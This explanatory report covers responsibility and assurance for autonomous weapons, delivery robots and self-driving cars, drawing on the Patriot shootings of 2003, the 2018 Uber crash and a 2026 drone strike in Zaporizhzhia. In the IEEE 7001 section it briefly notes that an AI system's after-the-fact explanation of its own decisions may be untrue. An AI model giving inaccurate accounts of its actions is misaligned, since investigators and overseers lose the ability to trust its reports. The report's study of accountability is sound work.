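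A recognition drone could receive none of this oversight. Staff at the testing office worried that the armed services might avoid some operational tests by using a faster route for buying weapons. GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require the office to oversee programmes on that route, as well as classified ones. In June 2026, U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law.

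The Pentagon is bringing its drone programmes together. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*. On 30 September, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operational by 1 October. The new command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't arrive.

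A single command could make assurance easier, because one organisation would collect the failure records now scattered among the services. But its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly, and the mission statement Vincent quotes doesn't mention testing. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and officials plan to discuss its proposed acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December. If the command both bought and used the drones, it would, like the Army in the British example, be approving a weapon it wanted. Congress could require independent tests in the law that creates the command.

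## Assigning responsibility and learning from incidents

Suppose the Army's recognition drone attacks a bus. The operator trusted the software, the Army trusted the operator, and the official who approved the drone trusted the Army's figures. An assurance case should specify in advance what each of them must do, so that investigators can later establish who failed to do it and whether they had a fair chance to. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what certain machines do.

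### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough and control it.
2. If a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can fully do either.
3. So for some of what the machine does, it would be unfair to blame anyone.

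Matthias thought society had to face this gap or give up such machines, which was unrealistic.

Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), a year before the paper on how to design them:

1. Fighting a just war requires that somebody can justly answer for the deaths.
2. The programmers can't, because an autonomous weapon makes choices they neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares them to the parents of a child who has left home.
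3. The commander can't, because the weapon chose the target and the commander's orders did not.
4. The weapon can't, because nobody can punish a thing that doesn't suffer.
5. So it is unethical to use such weapons.

One reply is that people can be responsible for a risk even if they can't predict the accident. Nobody knows which bus the drone will attack, but if trials show about four wrongful attacks a year, whoever approves the drone has knowingly accepted that number. Someone is also responsible if the trials were never run. This answers steps 2 and 3 for most machines whose software doesn't change after release and whose errors can be measured. It works less well for a machine that keeps learning, because last month's error rate may no longer apply.

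Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare military robots to bridges. Engineers build to an agreed tolerance for failure, and if they meet it, a death within that tolerance may be nobody's fault, though whoever set the tolerance has to defend it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest that a senior officer could volunteer in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That would formally settle who is responsible, but an officer who cannot also limit how the weapon is used would only be a scapegoat.

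Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, cite the philosopher Lauritz Munch's point that a responsibility gap can benefit individuals by sparing them unfair blame and relieving them of hard decisions. They still want to close such gaps where possible, because in practice an operator may be blamed anyway and nobody learns how to prevent the next accident. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* adds that years of scholarship have not resolved the gap in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. This criticism fairly applies to any army that thinks it is enough to name a responsible person in its paperwork.

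### Four kinds of responsibility

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Causal responsibility means being a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the main one.
- Role responsibility means having a task, or a moral or legal duty, that comes with a job.
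- Legal liability means facing punishment or having to pay compensation. For negligence, a person must have owed the victim a duty of care and broken it, and the breach must have caused a harm within the scope of that duty.
- Moral responsibility means having caused something voluntarily, when one could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. To deserve blame, a person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

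A machine can be responsible in the sense of causing harm or having tasks. It can't be legally liable because it isn't a legal person, and Porter and colleagues don't hold it morally responsible because it can't choose to act differently. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm from military teams of people and machines, lists a fifth sense of responsibility, taken from the Edinburgh Declaration on responsible AI, which is how trustworthy a person or organisation is.

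An invented failure in the delivery fleet shows that the four do not always coincide. A robot stops at dusk in front of a mobility scooter, and the rider crashes into it and breaks a wrist. A software update had made the robot's rear sensor less sensitive in poor light. The engineer who wrote the update had reported the problem, but the release manager released it anyway to meet a deadline. The company had assigned one remote supervisor to watch 20 robots, and the supervisor's screen showed a warning two seconds before the crash.

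| | Causal | Role | Legal | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Yes, it stopped | A task: detect people behind it | None | None |
| Remote supervisor | Slight: didn't intervene | Watch 20 robots and step in | A possible claim, but a weak one | Little, with two seconds and 20 robots |
| Engineer | Yes, wrote the update | Test it and report faults | Unlikely | Little, having reported the fault |
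| Release manager | Yes, released it | Hold back unsafe updates | Possible, though the employer would usually pay | Yes, knew of the fault and could have waited |
| Company | Yes, set the staffing and the deadline | Run the fleet safely | Probably liable for negligence | Yes, through the managers who made those decisions |

The supervisor would be the easiest person to blame, because failing to press a button is simple to describe. The release manager made their decision weeks earlier, and the only record of it may be an email.

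One person's responsibility can also change from one moment to the next. Porter and colleagues consider a hypothetical collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. The crewless ship's remote operator sees the danger but loses the radio link before they can change its course. The operator isn't morally responsible for failing to steer, because steering was impossible without the link, but might be responsible for failing to warn the other crew.

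### Checking the roles before anyone is hurt

Most of the faults in that table were visible before the crash. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The supervisor's role is not achievable with the support available, and the release manager's involves a conflict if the company rewards the same person for releasing on time and for stopping unsafe releases.

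Ryan and colleagues turn this into a method that safety engineers will recognise. A team maps the people, organisations and machines involved, their tasks and the information that passes between them. The team then applies guidewords such as "missing", "overloaded", "misassigned", "late" and "conflict" to each task and asks how that would affect safety. For the robots, "late" leads to the two-second warning and "overloaded" to the 20 robots. "Missing" might reveal that nobody was required to check how well the robots detected scooters after an update.

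The results can go into the safety case. According to Ryan and colleagues, courts may use the safety case after an accident to work out where the risk arose, and a person who diligently followed good practice can use it as a defence. But this also gives a company's lawyers a reason to write the supervisor's duties very broadly and the company's very narrowly, so a reviewer should check the role descriptions for this.

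The method has had little testing. Its inventors applied it to a fatal crash whose causes they already knew, as they acknowledge, and to a diabetes prediction system they were building themselves.

### Why the nearest operator takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Kaas and colleagues applied to clinicians who may be blamed for Dora's mistakes. Elish argues that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human. Lawyers use a related term, "liability sink", for the person who is held legally liable because they are the easiest to sue.

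The operator is usually the last person who could have prevented the harm, and often has the formal job of doing so. Investigators who ask only whether the operator did that job will often find that the operator did not. They also need to ask whether a normal person could have done it, and the evidence suggests that people often cannot.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when other information contradicts them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) pooled trials of medical decision software and found that wrong advice raised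 the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no software.

The hypothetical Army assessment assumed that the drone's operator would catch 95% of mistaken targets, leaving one wrongful attack every ten years. If the operator did only as well as the most experienced radiologists reading mammograms, there would be about 1.1 a year. Checking targets is a different task, though, so soldiers might do better or worse.

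### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because of how it was flying. The classification rules covered such missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms, and they lacked outside information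 they should have had because some of their communications equipment had not arrived. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

The board therefore traced the deaths to design, training, equipment and procedures as well as to the crew's decision to fire. Defining the operating conditions properly would have exposed the first fault, because engineers would have had to ask which missiles Iraq had. An exercise with a friendly aircraft whose transponder was switched off would have exposed the second by showing how often crews fired on it.

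The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the coalition had some 60 Patriot deployments, so Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that much exposure, even a very rare error could kill somebody. A test programme with a few hundred encounters would almost certainly have missed it.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

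On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and published a timeline in tenths of a second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It had no provision for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

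The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the danger or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. By design, it then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

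The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash and for nearly a third of the trip. The NTSB found that a television programme was streaming on Vasquez's phone throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

Uber had removed other protections. It disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking because that system's radar and the radar in Uber's driving system could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber also reduced the number of operators per car from two to one, so one person had to watch the road and log unusual events on a tablet. Uber had cameras facing the operators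 but rarely reviewed the footage, even though it had shown 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and safety culture as contributing factors. The board doesn't assign legal blame. Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez but declined to charge Uber. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Vasquez's lawyer replied that, without a second employee in the car, a crash had only been a matter of time. Vasquez's lawyers also disputed the phone evidence, saying Vasquez had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

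Vasquez bears real responsibility, because even if supervising a test car is an impossible role, she wasn't doing her best at it while watching a screen. But Uber's managers had more control than she did and more time to think. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, so no court tested the company's civil liability, which Ryan and colleagues regret.

Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed in front of the car, so the company knew about this hazard. The main fault was that no software requirement addressed it, which an ordinary hazard analysis would have exposed. The fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times, which shows that mileage is poor evidence about a hazard the designers have left out of the requirements.

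A separate check on the operator's role would have covered these points:

| What to check | In Tempe | A test before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact | Stage the hazard on a track and measure the time left after the alarm |
| Information shown | No alert when the car recognised the emergency and delayed braking | Stop the trial at random and ask operators what the car has detected |
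| Authority to stop | The operator could always take over, but only after the crash did Uber let any employee request a halt to testing over safety | Have a junior employee ask for a halt, and record what managers do |
| Training | At least three weeks, with few checks afterwards | Measure attention after hours of uneventful driving |

Uber fixed much of this within nine months. It put a second person back in each car, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and kept Volvo's braking switched on. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

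### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone's software had chosen its final target (summarised in Meduza's *NYT*, 2026). Investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to choose something to hit, such as a propane tank, from the types of object it had learned to recognise.

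The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone never reached a tank, but failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

The evidence that the drone acted alone is good but indirect. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and this drone's group of about six transmitted no radio signals. Some contained a small computer that Nvidia identified from photographs as its own. But the findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

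If the account is right, the strike is a weak example of a responsibility gap. People chose a petrol station in a city, knowing that civilians use petrol stations, and sent an explosive drone that nobody could call back. They could foresee that it might kill someone without predicting which tank it would pick. The problem is that nobody outside Russia can identify these people or hold them accountable.

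Two earlier steps could have exposed the faults. Flight tests among buildings should have shown that the drone couldn't reliably get round them. A legal review, followed by a commander's judgement about this station, would have had to consider whether it was a military objective and how many people were likely to be there. But assurance only helps if the people using it regard what it finds as a fault, and an army that doesn't mind killing civilians has no reason to act on the results.

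### Records that investigators can use

Investigators learned partly by luck what the Zaporizhzhia drones were meant to attack. According to Ukrainian officials, the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and the code for its targets.

In 2017, Alan Winfield, who built the consequence engine, and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store time-stamped data from the robot's sensors and its internal state, including its decisions. In the West Hollywood collision, such a recorder could have shown whether the delivery robot reversed into Mark Chaney's scooter, as he said it did. Winfield and colleagues also argue that processes for investigating accidents need to exist before ethical machines are ready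 for real use, since a recorder is of little use if nobody has the right to read its data.

The Uber investigation shows how much good records can establish about a crash. Vasquez told investigators that the tablet had been the distraction, but its log showed no interaction at that point in the trip. The car's data also showed that the software had repeatedly misclassified Herzberg. Uber's records of its own oversight were the weakest, since it couldn't document how often managers had checked the operators' videos. Companies therefore need to record staffing decisions, approvals and ignored warnings as well as data from the machine.

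IEEE 7001, a standard approved in 2021, gives designers a way to specify how transparent a system should be. It has levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 and applies them separately to users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written information on how the system should behave in typical situations |
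| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation, adapted to the user |

The higher levels for investigators require more complete records, including the reasons for decisions. Separate scales are useful because a delivery robot could give good explanations to the company that runs it but none to the person on the scooter. However, a system's explanation may not be true, especially if the system uses a language model, so investigators should trust recorded inputs and actions more than an account the system generates afterwards.

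Military recorders also pose a security risk, because an enemy who captures a drone can read whatever it stored. Armies therefore have good reason to encrypt or erase the data. If the drone has an antenna, they could first transmit a copy to their own side. In most cases, only the people whose conduct the record might expose will then be able to read it.

### Who answers on the road, and who in war

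Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets the "careful and competent" standard, also changes who is responsible for bad driving. For each vehicle it authorises, the government will hold a company responsible as the "authorised self-driving entity". The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. The user still has to insure the car and take over when the car properly requests it with enough warning. That warning makes the user's role achievable, which it would not be if the car handed over control 0.2 seconds before a crash.

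If the company's cars drive badly, the regulator can fine it, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but the company isn't prosecuted as a driver would be. It commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds relevant information, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Victims claim under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove which part of the software failed. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to reduce future risk, not to assign blame.

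The immunity would probably not have helped Vasquez. It covers users of authorised self-driving vehicles, whereas a trial has a safety driver because nobody has yet shown that the car can drive itself safely. Trial companies could still create moral crumple zones, so regulators should look closely at how these companies use their safety drivers.

People have no similar protection from military systems. For road vehicles, the regulator is separate from the company and can withdraw permission, whereas a defence ministry buys, approves and uses the weapon itself. British policy names accountable senior officers, but they answer to the ministry rather than to the families of the people in the bus.

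Compensation is also harder to get. No compulsory insurance covers harm on the battlefield. English courts recognise combat immunity, which blocks many negligence claims arising from active operations, and American law has a similar exception for the military's combatant activities. American suppliers can often defend themselves by showing that they built what the government specified. Under international law, a state owes reparation when it breaks the laws of war, but individual victims usually have no court where they can claim it. If the attack was lawful and the civilian deaths were proportionate, the state owes no reparation.

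Criminal law leaves another gap. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake by an operator who trusted the software would rarely count as one. Commanders can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented, but a drone can't commit a crime, so that doctrine doesn't easily extend to its errors.

Governments could adopt parts of the civil model without waiting for a treaty. They could pay victims of mistaken strikes without requiring proof of fault and give investigators outside the chain of command access to the recorded data. The opinion article *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026) calls for international agreements that include authority to investigate incidents. Such authority would have helped in Zaporizhzhia only if Russia had accepted it.
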